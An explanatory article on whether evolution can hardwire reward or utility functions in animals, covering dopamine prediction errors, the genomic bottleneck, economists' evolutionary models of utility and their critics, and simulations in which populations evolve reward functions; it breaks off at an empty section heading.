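# Whether evolution can hardwire reward or utility functions in animals

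## What it would mean to hardwire a reward or a utility function

Animals seek food, water, warmth and mates, and they avoid pain and predators. According to evolutionary biology, animals have these preferences because ancestors that had them left more descendants. Psychology and neuroscience explain how an individual animal comes to act on its preferences, and much of that explanation concerns learning. An animal's genome does not change with experience, but much of what the animal needs to know, such as where to find food this year, depends on a time and place that no ancestor encountered. It is therefore unclear how far genes can specify in advance what an animal values. They might specify as little as a liking for one taste, or as much as a complete ranking of everything that could happen to the animal.

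"Hardwired" here means that a trait develops reliably from genes in a normal environment, without the animal having to learn it from examples. A rat with a hardwired liking for sugar would like sugar the first time it tasted it.

### Fitness, reward, learned value and utility

When a hungry rat in a cage presses a lever, it hears a click and then gets a drop of sugar water. Soon it presses the lever repeatedly. Four different quantities are relevant here, and writers on the subject often confuse them.

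A rat's fitness is the expected contribution of its descendants to later generations. A taste for sugar raised the fitness of ancestral rats because sugar provides energy. The rat need not want descendants or represent them in any way. A sterilised rat still works for sugar. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) ties reward closely to evolutionary success but makes an exception for addictive drugs, which act on the same brain mechanisms without reliably improving welfare or fitness.

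Reward trains the rat's behaviour. The textbook chapter *What Can Different Brains Do with Reward?* (2011) uses the standard operational definition of a reward as anything that increases the behaviour that leads to it. Primary rewards, such as food, water, salt and sex, meet biological needs directly, while secondary rewards become rewarding by association with primary ones. Sugar is a primary reward if the rat finds it rewarding without earlier learning. The click becomes a secondary reward. A reward function is the rule that turns the rat's situation into a training signal, for example "ten units when sugar touches the tongue, otherwise zero".

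Learned value is the rat's estimate, based on experience, of how much reward will follow from a situation or an act. The lever has learned value, and almost certainly no other kind, because wild rats do not encounter levers.

A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents an agent's choices. If a rat always takes sugar over water and water over quinine, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent its choices, and so do 30, 5 and 1. Because the function only describes the rat's choices, no neuron has to encode the numbers.

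### How reward becomes learned value

Temporal difference learning, an algorithm that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, gives a standard account of how the lever gains its value. At each moment the algorithm computes a reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward now, V(now) is the total reward that the rat expected from this moment onward, and V(next) is the total it expects from the next moment onward. The discount factor γ, a number between zero and one, reduces the weight of later rewards. *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* gives the same formula and points out that δ stays at zero when the predictions are perfect.

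Suppose sugar is worth 10, γ is 0.9, and each trial has three steps: the rat sees the lever, hears the click and receives the sugar. The rat's value estimates all start at zero. Suppose also that each error corrects the relevant estimate completely, although real animals learn more gradually.

| Trial | δ at the lever | δ at the click | δ when sugar is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
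| 3 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (no sugar) | 0 | 0 | −10 |

On the first trial the sugar is unexpected, so δ = 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 10, and the third step now has a value of 10. On the second trial the click leads to that step, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and the click now has a value of 9. On the third trial the lever leads to the click, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1. By the fourth trial the rat predicts everything. On the fifth trial the dispenser is empty, so δ = 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, and the estimates begin to fall.

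Many dopamine neurons, cells in the midbrain that release the chemical messenger dopamine, fire in much this way. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea to monkey recordings from 1997. In those recordings, 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons fired more for an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and did not react to a fully expected reward. Later experimenters replicated the pattern in other species and showed that artificially stimulating these neurons makes rats learn about a cue they would otherwise ignore. But the formula does not explain why dopamine also supports learning without a reward, or why some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar size. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the theory considerably or to drop it, though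 the formula is still a good approximation for a rat with one lever and one kind of sugar.

The obvious candidate for hardwiring in the formula is r, because development could connect sweet receptors on the tongue to whatever circuit delivers reward. Genes are unlikely to specify the value of this particular lever, which depends on how one particular cage works, although they might supply a starting estimate for simple stimuli. *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc* models the dopamine neurons with a separate input for each term. In that model too, the reward signal comes from elsewhere in the brain, while the value signal comes from circuits that learn.

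Genes may also supply the arithmetic. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) used light to activate one class of neurons in the striatum, a region that stores learned values, in mice with no training on the task. They tried seven patterns of activation, including steady pulses, a rising ramp and a falling ramp. Dopamine release jumped when the activity began and dipped when it stopped, as the subtraction requires if those neurons carry V. The balance between the quick rise and the slower dip implied a γ of about 0.53 per second, close to one earlier estimate (0.56) and well below another (about 0.9). The result shows that the circuit needs no training on the task, but these mice had been eating and drinking all their lives, so we can't tell whether it would develop in an animal without any experience of reward.

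### Why a reward function is not yet a utility function

An agent has a utility function only if its preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitive means that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. These two conditions are enough if the list of outcomes is finite. For choices among gambles, preferences must also meet other conditions, including continuity, which means roughly that a small change in probability can make up for a small change in amount.

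A rat can have a definite reward function without having a utility function. Imagine three levers that deliver sugar, where each drop always gives the rat the same reward. Lever A gives one drop after one second, B gives two drops after four seconds, and C gives three drops after seven. Suppose the rat takes the larger amount when the delays differ by three seconds or less, and the quicker option when they differ by more. It chooses B over A and C over B, but it chooses A over C, since those delays differ by six seconds. No set of numbers can represent these choices, because A would need a number both lower and higher than C's.

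To get from reward to utility, the rat would need a single reward signal, accurate estimates of what follows from each act, and a habit of always choosing by those estimates. Each can fail separately. Evolutionary theory can explain why natural selection might favour animals that come close to this, and choice experiments can test whether real animals do. Schultz reports that in the laboratory, monkeys' choices among amounts of juice satisfy completeness, transitivity and continuity, and their dopamine responses follow the utility curve implied by those choices. This is good evidence for a consistent scale within one kind of reward, but it doesn't show whether the same scale extends to mates, danger and offspring.

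An animal whose choices seem inconsistent may still have a utility function. A rat that prefers sugar when hungry and sleep when full, for example, may have one utility function over outcomes that include the state of its body. But if an observer can redescribe the outcomes after seeing the choices, any sequence of choices can be made consistent. The claim that an animal has a utility function is therefore informative only if the observer fixes the list of outcomes beforehand.

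### Four claims, and a distinction between values and actions

"Evolution hardwired what animals want" can mean at least four things, and evidence for a weak version does not carry over to a stronger one.

1. **Genes wire a sensor to reward.** Sweetness on the tongue triggers the reward signal.
2. **Genes set a drive.** A drive is a motivation that grows as a bodily variable, such as salt or temperature, moves away from its set point, the level at which the body tends to hold it. The same sugar then rewards a hungry rat more than a full one.
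3. **Genes make a learned concept rewarding.** A learned concept is a category that the brain forms from experience, such as "my nest" or "the dominant male". Genes cannot fix in advance which neurons will come to represent it.
4. **Genes specify one utility function over all outcomes.** Food, safety, mates and young all have places in a single consistent ranking.

Even the first is open to dispute. *What Can Different Brains Do with Reward?* argues that evolution produced no dedicated reward receptors, and that animals must learn the sensory properties of rewards. If that is true of sugar, genes make some later consequence of eating rewarding, and the animal learns to value the sweet taste as it learns to value the click.

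An animal can come to want something it has a concept of without any gene referring to that concept, so it is easy to accept the third claim too quickly. Byrnes (2026), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, separates innate drives, which he equates with primary rewards, from explicit goals such as getting out of debt. In his account, these goals arise as the drives interact with what the brain has learned.

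All four claims concern values, but genes can also produce useful behaviour without specifying any value. Mice flee from a dark shape that expands overhead, which in nature is often a diving bird. Byrnes describes the reaction as a brainstem detector connected directly to an escape circuit. The mouse need not find the shape unpleasant, or safety rewarding, to run. One can test whether an animal values a result by seeing whether it will learn an arbitrary new act to get it. A rat's licking and swallowing when sugar touches its tongue could be a reflex, but pressing a lever to get sugar could not, because nothing in the rat's inherited repertoire connects levers with sugar.

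### What fits into a genome

A simple count limits what genes can spell out. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four bases, which takes two bits, so the whole amounts to 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between them. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calculates that naming the target of one synapse among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits. A full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every base pair did nothing but wire the brain. (Zador rounds the shortfall up to at least six orders of magnitude.)

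The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to list all of the worm's neural wiring. The worm has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection among them takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome holds roughly 200 million. Zador argues that for large brains, genes must instead encode rules for wiring, and that innate abilities must be compressed to fit through this "genomic bottleneck". A rule can be far shorter than a full description of what it builds; for example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) adds that growing tissue organises itself, so the finished animal has more structure than its genome lists.

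Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how far such compression can go in artificial neural networks. They alternated between training a large network to recognise handwritten digits and training a much smaller "genomic" network to generate the large network's connection strengths from labels on each pair of neurons. The large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the genomic network had 1,973. Before any training of its own, a large network generated this way classified 94% of new digits correctly, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% by chance. When the genomic network had only 613 adjustable numbers, the score was still 79%. In a simple shooting game, performance before training stayed excellent at about 3,500-fold compression, but the main demonstration with a simulated running animal used only 4.9-fold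 compression.

These figures show that a short code can carry a complicated skill. Whether natural selection would find such a code remains open, because the experimenters fed what each large network had learned back into its "genome", which biological inheritance does not do. The small networks also carried skills rather than values, and in the games the reward came from outside the networks, so the work is indirect evidence about inherited values.

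A reward rule takes much less information to specify than a skill. Suppose that development distinguishes 4,096 types of neuron. Naming one type takes 12 bits, so "connect sweet-taste cells to reward cells" takes about 24, plus a few more for the strength of the connection. Specifying how to make the cell types takes far more information, but the animal needs most of them anyway. The genome has too few base pairs to list every synapse, but ample room for thousands of such rules. A compact rule must refer to something that development can identify beforehand, such as a cell type or a chemical marker. It can therefore refer to a sweet receptor, but not directly to a neuron that came to represent "my nest" only through experience.

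### Where such rules could act

Seven parts of the brain recur in the evidence.

- Dopamine neurons send many of their fibres to the striatum and, as described above, often signal reward prediction errors.
- The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors the state of the body and regulates hunger, thirst and hormones.
- The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, runs basic reflexes and receives early signals from the senses, taste included.
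- The superior colliculus, in the upper brainstem, takes input from the eyes and can set off quick turning or escape.
- The striatum, deep in the forebrain, learns which situations and acts lead to reward.
- The amygdala, also in the forebrain, learns which stimuli signal danger or reward.
- The cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, builds detailed categories and predictions from experience.

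Byrnes proposes that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the species-specific rules, while more than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts without useful content and learns from scratch. That would explain why vision has two processing systems. Genes can connect a detector in the superior colliculus to an escape circuit, but they can't do the same with a pattern in the visual cortex if the cells that will represent it can't be predicted. Byrnes's division is a hypothesis, and Zador places more innate structure in the cortex. He suggests that inherited circuits there provide the basis for face recognition, while each individual learns particular faces.

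### Lehrman's objection to "innate"

The claim that a reward or utility function is hardwired faces an old objection to calling behaviour innate. In the 1920s the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo derided the theory of instincts as "finished psychology". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) recounts, he thought that calling behaviour instinctive discouraged people from looking for the effects of early experience. In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman renewed the attack against Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. According to *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, Lehrman accepted that animals without relevant experience can behave in stereotyped ways typical of their species, but he disputed Lorenz's interpretation. One of his examples was the pecking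 of newly hatched chicks, which Kuo had traced back to head movements inside the egg. Calling the pecking innate would have ended the inquiry while there was still something to find. Niko Tinbergen, Lorenz's closest ally, largely conceded the point, telling Lorenz in a 1961 letter that ethologists had been too glib in assuming that such behaviour was innate.

Philosophers have since tried to define innateness as genetic specification, uniform development across environments, development that resists disturbance, or a psychological disposition that the environment merely triggers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes problems with each definition, and some scholars would abandon the word.

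The definition of "hardwired" given at the outset is narrower. It specifies which experience a trait does not need and leaves open how the trait develops. The phrase "in a normal environment" matters because genes never act alone. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* makes this point even for proteins, which genes "code" only when the cell provides the right conditions. A hardwired liking for sugar can therefore depend on normal nutrition, spontaneous activity in the growing nerves, or movements in the womb, but not on having tasted sugar and learned what follows.

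An experimenter can check that condition by withholding the experience, but withholding it completely is difficult. A rat pup on a diet without added sugar has still drunk its mother's milk, which contains the sugar lactose, so a clean test has to come before the first feed.

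## Why natural selection might build a utility function

A genome has room for thousands of rules like "connect sweet-taste cells to reward cells", but that doesn't explain why selection would favour such rules over inherited actions, such as heading for the river, digging under a certain kind of bush or running from a certain shape. Several economists argue that inherited wants do better than inherited actions when an animal's surroundings change faster than its genes can.

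Arthur Robson's *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001) treats evolution as a principal-agent problem, an idea Robson credits to his fellow economist Ken Binmore. In the usual version, a firm's owner (the principal) wants profit but cannot see what happens from day to day, while the manager (the agent) can but has other interests. The owner therefore pays the manager in a way that makes profitable decisions attractive. In Robson's version, natural selection is the principal and the animal is the agent. Selection can build in facts that held for thousands of generations, such as that food helps, while the animal can find out facts that hold only now, such as where the food is today. A utility function lets the animal act on both. Selection has no plans, so the analogy is shorthand for lineages with some wants outgrowing lineages with others.

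### An example with two valleys

Suppose food grows each year in one of two valleys, at random, and each animal gets one chance to look for it. An animal leaves 4 offspring if it finds the food and 1 if it doesn't. One lineage inherits the rule "go to the east valley". Its members are right half the time, so they average (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 offspring. Another lineage inherits a liking for food, and its members use local signs, such as circling birds or a smell on the wind, to work out where the food is. If they read the signs correctly 90% of the time, they average 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 offspring.

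If the two lineages start out equal in number and each animal faces its own pair of valleys, the second outnumbers the first by about 50 to 1 after ten generations. The lead grows faster if the food is in the same valley for everyone, because the first lineage then quadruples in a good year and only replaces itself in a bad one, so over the long run it doubles each year instead of growing 2.5-fold. Robson gives the general rule that selection favours the highest average number of offspring when each animal's luck is independent, and the highest average logarithm of that number when a whole lineage shares the same luck.

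Wanting food and reading signs adds 1.2 offspring per animal. If growing and feeding the necessary brain reduces offspring by more than that, natural selection favors the fixed rule. It also favors the fixed rule if the signs are no better than chance, because the brain then reduces offspring without providing any benefit.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a fuller version with many foods and many places to look for them, in which the number of offspring depends on the whole diet. If the chance of finding each food in each place had stayed the same for long enough, selection could have fixed where the animal goes and how long it spends on each food. If those chances keep changing and the animal can observe them, it does best to inherit the formula that relates diet to number of offspring as its utility function, and to make those choices itself.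 A taste for a balanced diet, for example, could reflect the experience of many generations, which no individual could gather in one life.

In these examples the animal already knows the odds or can read them from signs. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson 2001), the animal has to learn them by choosing repeatedly between two gambles. It tries the gambles in turn, keeps a running total of the difference in utility, and settles on the one that is ahead once the difference is large enough. If its utility matches the rate at which each outcome produces offspring, this simple rule is enough for the best long-run result, and the animal needs no beliefs about probabilities.

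### Why animals want anything besides offspring

If natural selection favors only traits that leave more descendants, it is odd that animals value food, warmth and sex for their own sake. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows that an animal that fully understood the causes and statistics of its world would do best by valuing only offspring, and would eat because it knew that eating leads to offspring.

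No real animal has that understanding, and none can gain it by counting its offspring, because it has too few. Robson and Robalino illustrate this with two options. Option A gives 2 offspring with probability 2/3 and 1 otherwise, while option B gives 2 with probability 1/3 and 1 otherwise. An animal that tries each once, keeps the one that gave more offspring and tosses a coin after a tie will settle on B a third of the time. After settling, it averages about 1.56 offspring, compared with 1.67 for an animal that always chooses A because it inherited a preference for it.

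Robson compares such preferences to the scoring system of Deep Blue, a chess program of the 1990s. The program could not calculate every line of play to the end of the game, so it looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting pieces and positions. A queen has value only because it helps win the game, but a program that scores queens highly wins more often. Similarly, valuing food for its own sake helps an animal leave more offspring.

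Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask what utility should contain when selection and the animal each hold part of the relevant information. They first set aside two simple answers. An animal born with all of its ancestors' information could simply value offspring. But people are not born knowing, for instance, that the match between their immune system and a mate's affects their children's health, although they seem to find the smell of compatible mates pleasant. Alternatively, an animal could inherit a utility of 1 for the right act in every possible situation and 0 for every other act. It would then have no use for inference, yet people draw inferences all the time.

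In the remaining case, the utility function carries the ancestral information and stays fixed, while the animal supplies the local information. Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain conditions, the animal can then make exactly the choice that someone with both kinds of information would make. One utility function that achieves this is

U = y + α(x, s)

where y is the number of offspring, x is what the animal does, and s is the ancestral information. The second term is a liking or dislike for the act itself, over and above its expected effect on offspring.

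Suppose an animal has to decide how much fat to eat, and its fitness falls with the square of its distance from the best amount. Ancestral experience suggests 10 units, the animal's own observations suggest 6, and the two are equally reliable, so the best guess is 8. An animal that valued only offspring and had only its own observations would eat 6. If it also inherits a penalty of (x − 10)², where x is the amount it eats, it will eat 8. If the ancestral information is three times as reliable as the animal's own, the best guess is 9, and the penalty must be three times as large to make the animal eat that amount. The strength of an inherited desire therefore depends on both how important the thing is and how much ancestral information adds to what the animal can find out for itself.

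Rayo and Robson apply this to a hiker on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers pose the greater total danger. People almost never have a good reason to approach a large carnivore, so ancestral information about bears is precise. They often have good reasons to cross a river, and whether it is safe depends on conditions the hiker can see. The anecdote fits the theory, but Rayo and Robson did not measure either fear.

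The proof shows that a utility function can work, but not that it is the only mechanism that can. In the model, the fully informed animal and the automaton make the same choices as the animal with inherited likings. Rayo and Robson accept this, and suggest that the use of utility may be "harmless phylogenetic happenstance", an accident of ancestry. They argue against the alternatives informally, based on what brains can plausibly do.

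### Likings that correct mistakes

Samuelson and Swinkels start from a different limitation. Their animal receives evidence of varying quality but has to interpret all of it in the same way, because selection cannot supply a separate rule for every situation. It can accept an option, such as eating something, or reject it. Success, meaning survival to reproduce, is worth 1 to the animal, and the act of accepting is worth some inherited amount y. The animal accepts if

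y + δ > 0

where δ is its estimate of how much accepting raises the chance of success. If its estimates are right, the best value of y is zero. If they are wrong, y should make the animal undecided exactly where the true average advantage is zero.

In one of their examples, the chance of success after eating is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal perceives it correctly. The chance after refusing is always 1/3, but the animal perceives it as a random number from 0 to 1. When the two options seem equal to the animal, eating is actually better by 1/6 on average. The best inherited liking for eating is 1/3. An animal without the liking succeeds 50% of the time and one with it 52.5%, while an animal that knew everything would succeed 55.6% of the time. The inherited liking recovers nearly half of the success lost to bad information.

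Samuelson and Swinkels also explain why selection might adjust likings more easily than knowledge. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour the degree of liking that works best, however complicated the effects of vitamin A on the body. Building in knowledge of those effects would take far more genetic changes, which would also have to be far more coordinated.

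A liking corrects errors, so it should be strongest where the animal's judgement is least trustworthy. People can choose not to blink for only a few seconds, and Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that people have rarely had good evidence that not blinking was wise. They apply similar reasoning to fear. Suppose a swamp with poisonous snakes kills one visitor in 1,000 and leaves the rest unharmed, while a poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous per encounter, but someone who eats it will probably survive and learn to avoid it. Someone who crosses the swamp every day gets no warning and has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 crossings. Selection should therefore favour a more stubborn fear of snakes than of mushrooms.

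Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, agree that likings fill gaps in an animal's predictions. But they object to the claim, which they attribute to Samuelson and Swinkels, that the strength of a liking is unrelated to how much the act contributes to fitness. They reply that if animals tend to underrate good acts and overrate bad ones, likings that fill the gaps will track fitness. The reply is sound, but Samuelson and Swinkels don't make that claim. They write that very valuable acts, such as fleeing from dangerous animals, will tend to carry strong urges.

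Visible food complicates the idea that evolution would build a single utility function. Hunters can often judge whether a hunting trip is too dangerous, but they are worse at judging whether it is safe to skip a meal, because famine can follow many good years. A liking for meat strong enough to make them eat the steak in front of them would also lead them to hunt recklessly. Samuelson and Swinkels show that selection may instead favor a moderate liking for meat and an extra discomfort at leaving visible food uneaten. How much a person values a salad then depends on whether there is also a steak on the table. Standard economics assumes that a person's ranking of two dishes doesn't depend on what else is on offer, so the evolutionary argument for utility here predicts a departure from the standard utility function.

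### Utility as activity in the brain

In all of these models, utility could just be a description of choices. Robson and Samuelson (2024) make the stronger claim, which Robson and Robalino adopt, that utility is "substantive", meaning that measurable brain activity encodes it and drives choice. They distinguish this from "representational" utility, which only summarises what an animal chooses, and from "hedonic" utility, which is also felt as pleasure. They are more tentative about whether utility is hedonic.

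Their main evidence is the match between monkeys' dopamine responses to juice and the utility curve implied by their choices. In the 2014 experiment they cite, Schultz and two colleagues drew the curve by finding the guaranteed amount of juice that each monkey treated as equal to an even gamble between two other amounts. The match does not establish that the dopamine activity drives choice, because similar curves could arise if the neurons only helped the monkeys learn. In *(F)utility Exposed*, the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli argues that attempts to measure utility in the brain still face severe conceptual and evidential problems.

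If neurons carry utility, they must do so with a limited range and considerable noise. Robson and Robalino compare the problem to setting the range on a voltmeter. Suppose an animal choosing between two meals can tell only whether each is above or below one threshold, and guesses when both fall on the same side. It does best with the threshold at the median meal, but still picks the worse meal a quarter of the time. With nine thresholds that divide meals into ten equally common groups, the error rate drops to 5%. In a richer season the thresholds need to move up, and Robson and Robalino describe a simple rule that adjusts them as meals arrive. On this account, the same meal produces a stronger signal in a poor season than in a rich one. Genes would then specify which things count as better and how to adjust the scale, rather than a fixed number for each meal.

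### Vromen's critique

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, the philosopher of economics Jack Vromen objects that Robson's arguments don't support the conclusion that humans evolved "hard-wired utility functions", though he allows that the conclusion may turn out to be entirely right. Vromen was responding to Robson's papers from 1996 to 2002, so Robson and Robalino's 2025 paper shows how far Robson's case has moved since then.

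Vromen's first objection is that Robson invented the problems our ancestors supposedly faced. Choosing between two gambles with unknown odds is mathematically convenient, but Robson gives no evidence that it shaped anyone's emotions. The 2025 model of foods and places is an improvement, since animals do have to find food in places that change. But it includes no data on how quickly those places changed or how well ancestral animals could judge them, and the advantage of a utility function depends on both.

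Vromen also argues that Robson gives the animal too much intelligence. Robson holds that preferences evolved before advanced reasoning, yet his rule of thumb requires an animal to keep an accurate running total over many trials. Vromen proposes a simpler rule, in which the animal repeats an act if the last result was satisfying enough and otherwise switches. An animal with that rule could go on switching for ever, even with the ideal utility function. He concludes that Robson has really shown the value of intelligence. This goes too far as a general objection, because fairly small brains can handle such problems. Robson cites a 1978 experiment in which great tits, small European songbirds, chose between two options with unknown odds and came within 5% of the best possible payoff. But Vromen is right that the usefulness of a utility function depends on the animal's other abilities, and Robson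 and Robalino assume more ability than the earlier rule did, since their forager already knows the chance of finding each food in each place.

Vromen's most damaging objection is that Robson compares animals that have utility functions only with automata whose every choice is fixed. Vromen describes a third kind of animal, drawn from evolutionary psychology and from the work of Gerd Gigerenzer's research group on simple rules of thumb. It has many specialised mechanisms, or modules, for tasks such as finding food, choosing mates and avoiding predators. Each module switches on in particular circumstances, so the animal can behave flexibly without any general ability to compare outcomes. Modules may also be faster and make fewer mistakes on problems that recur.

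Suppose a third lineage in the two-valley example inherits the rule "go where the birds are circling", and the birds circle over the better valley 90% of the time. Its members also average 3.7 offspring, without comparing the value of anything. The original comparison therefore shows the advantage of using local signs, not of having a utility function. The liking for food helps only if the signs change. If the birds leave, the third lineage drops back to 2.5 offspring, while an animal that finds food rewarding can learn to follow a new sign. Even then, the animal needs only a signal that it has found food. It needs to rank options only if it also faces trade-offs, such as between a rich valley with wolves and a poor valley without them.

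Robson and Robalino argue for utility on the grounds that some conditions are too new for selection to have prepared a response. This is a good reason to expect learning, but their argument leaves out modules and doesn't settle whether one general system or many specialised ones would do the learning.

Robson also argued that fixed choices would require more inherited instructions than values would. Among 100 possible outcomes there are 4,950 pairs, so an animal that inherited the right choice for each pair would need 4,950 instructions, while one that inherited a value for each outcome would need only 100. Vromen replies that there is no reason to assume innate behaviour works pair by pair, and that comparing values takes effort every time an animal chooses. Both replies seem right, and the 2025 case for utility does not rely on counting instructions.

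Finally, Vromen objects that Robson offers no historical evidence that the rival types ever existed or competed. Robson and Robalino point out that fruit flies and sea snails have dopamine, and that opioid receptors, which seem to be involved in pleasure, go back at least 450 million years to the first vertebrates with jaws. So the chemistry of reward is far older than humans. But dopamine has many functions unrelated to value, and old molecules need not have carried utility from the start. Nor does this evidence show that animals with utility functions ever displaced animals with modules.

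### What genes would have to encode

Some of the disagreement comes from using "utility" in different senses. Robson also proved that any rule that does as well as possible for every set of odds must choose as if it had the utility function he describes. This would include a collection of modules, if it performed that well. Vromen's objections therefore count against inferring a ranking inside the head from successful behaviour, but not against representational utility. *Learning to Cooperate* (Dridi and Akçay, 2018), which models how inherited rewards evolve, likewise argues that proofs in evolutionary theory that animals will behave as if they maximise fitness offer little guidance on what, if anything, they maximise psychologically.

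The economists' models give a good reason to expect some inherited values in animals that have stable needs, face changing surroundings, and can learn easily enough. The models assume from the start that mutations can raise or lower the strength of each want. Robson acknowledged in 2001 that there was still little detailed evidence on how genes affect human behaviour.

Samuelson and Swinkels come closest to stating what such a mechanism would require. They write that selection can attach a value to the sight of an uneaten steak only if the steak stimulates the senses reliably enough, whatever the animal believes about it. Food can meet that condition through taste and smell, and a compatible mate perhaps through scent. High rank has no taste or smell, and an animal has to learn who outranks whom before it can tell its own rank.

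## Simulated populations that evolve their own rewards

Instead of calculating which wants selection should favour, as the economists did, researchers can simulate mutation and selection on a computer. Most of these simulations have two nested loops. In the inner loop, a simulated animal acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour over a single life. In the outer loop, animals reproduce and die, and each newborn inherits its parent's reward function with small random changes, but usually nothing that its parent learned. A reward function spreads if the animals that learn from it leave more offspring.

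### An inherited evaluation network

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, built an early version of this design. Their world was a grid with plants to eat, trees to hide in, walls and carnivores. Each agent had two small neural networks. The evaluation network turned what the agent sensed into a single score for how good its situation was. The agent inherited this network, and nothing in its life could change it. The action network chose the agent's moves. The agent inherited only its starting connections, and learning then altered them. A move became more likely if the score rose afterwards and less likely if the score fell, so the training signal was

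signal = E(now) − E(one step earlier)

where E is the score. This is the formula for the reward prediction error with r left out and γ set to 1. The inherited network therefore takes the place of V, as a finished estimate of how good each situation is that experience cannot correct. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, accordingly describe Ackley and Littman as having evolved secondary rewards.

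The original chapter left out many settings and had no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of each type of population. Populations that combined inheritance with learning lasted 1,075 steps on average, compared with 1,015 for learning alone, 837 for inheritance alone and 864 for agents that wandered at random. Inheritance added only 60 steps to learning, and populations with inheritance alone did not outlast those that wandered at random. Replacing the neural networks with short lists of rules added 202 steps. But these trials stopped at 2,000 steps, which gave selection little time. Ackley and Littman reported on populations after more than three million steps.

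In those long runs, early generations had to learn to approach plants, but later ones tended to do so from birth. This is an example of the Baldwin effect, in which selection gradually makes a learned behaviour innate. Batali and Grundy (1996) also observed the effect in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*. In one of their worlds, agents of the 400th generation performed better before any learning than agents of the 20th generation did after 100 rounds of learning.

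Ackley and Littman also described "shielding". Once the action network works well from birth, a faulty evaluation network does little harm, so selection stops removing its faults. An inherited value may therefore decay after the behaviour it trained becomes innate.

### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

Singh and colleagues asked which reward function an agent ought to inherit. In their framework, an agent spends its life learning from its reward function, and its fitness is calculated from the history of that life. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest average fitness across the environments the agent might face, so it depends on both those environments and how the agent learns.

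One of their examples is a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms. Food stays in one corner and water in another throughout an agent's life, but the corners differ from one life to the next. Eating stops hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one point of fitness. Drinking itself adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so it takes about ten steps on average to return.

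Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward function that copied fitness would have the same number twice in each row. Many reward functions did better than the best of these copies, and all that did so penalised thirst when the agent was hungry. The best penalty was 0.04, the difference between the two numbers in the top row. The difference in the bottom row matters less because the agent is hungry nearly all the time. Agents with much larger penalties kept their thirst down but ate too rarely.

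With unlimited time, an agent rewarded only for eating could learn to drink, because it can't keep eating otherwise. But the agent lives for only 75,000 steps, and drinking helps only after it has walked back to the food. With a small penalty for thirst, drinking improves its reward immediately. Sorg, Singh and Lewis claim more generally in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of agents with such limits.

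The optimal reward can favour an activity that has no benefit at the time. In another of Singh and colleagues' worlds, food is hidden in boxes, and the agent has to open a box and eat before the food escapes. In one version the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function penalised a hungry agent less for a half-open box (−0.01) than for a closed one (−0.05). Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which an observer might call play or curiosity, and could feed themselves as soon as food appeared. Agents whose reward copied fitness had to start learning at that point.

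Neither experiment included an evolving population. Singh and colleagues tested every reward function on a list, so their results show which rewards would serve an agent best, but not whether they would evolve through mutation and selection.

### Simulated prey and predators

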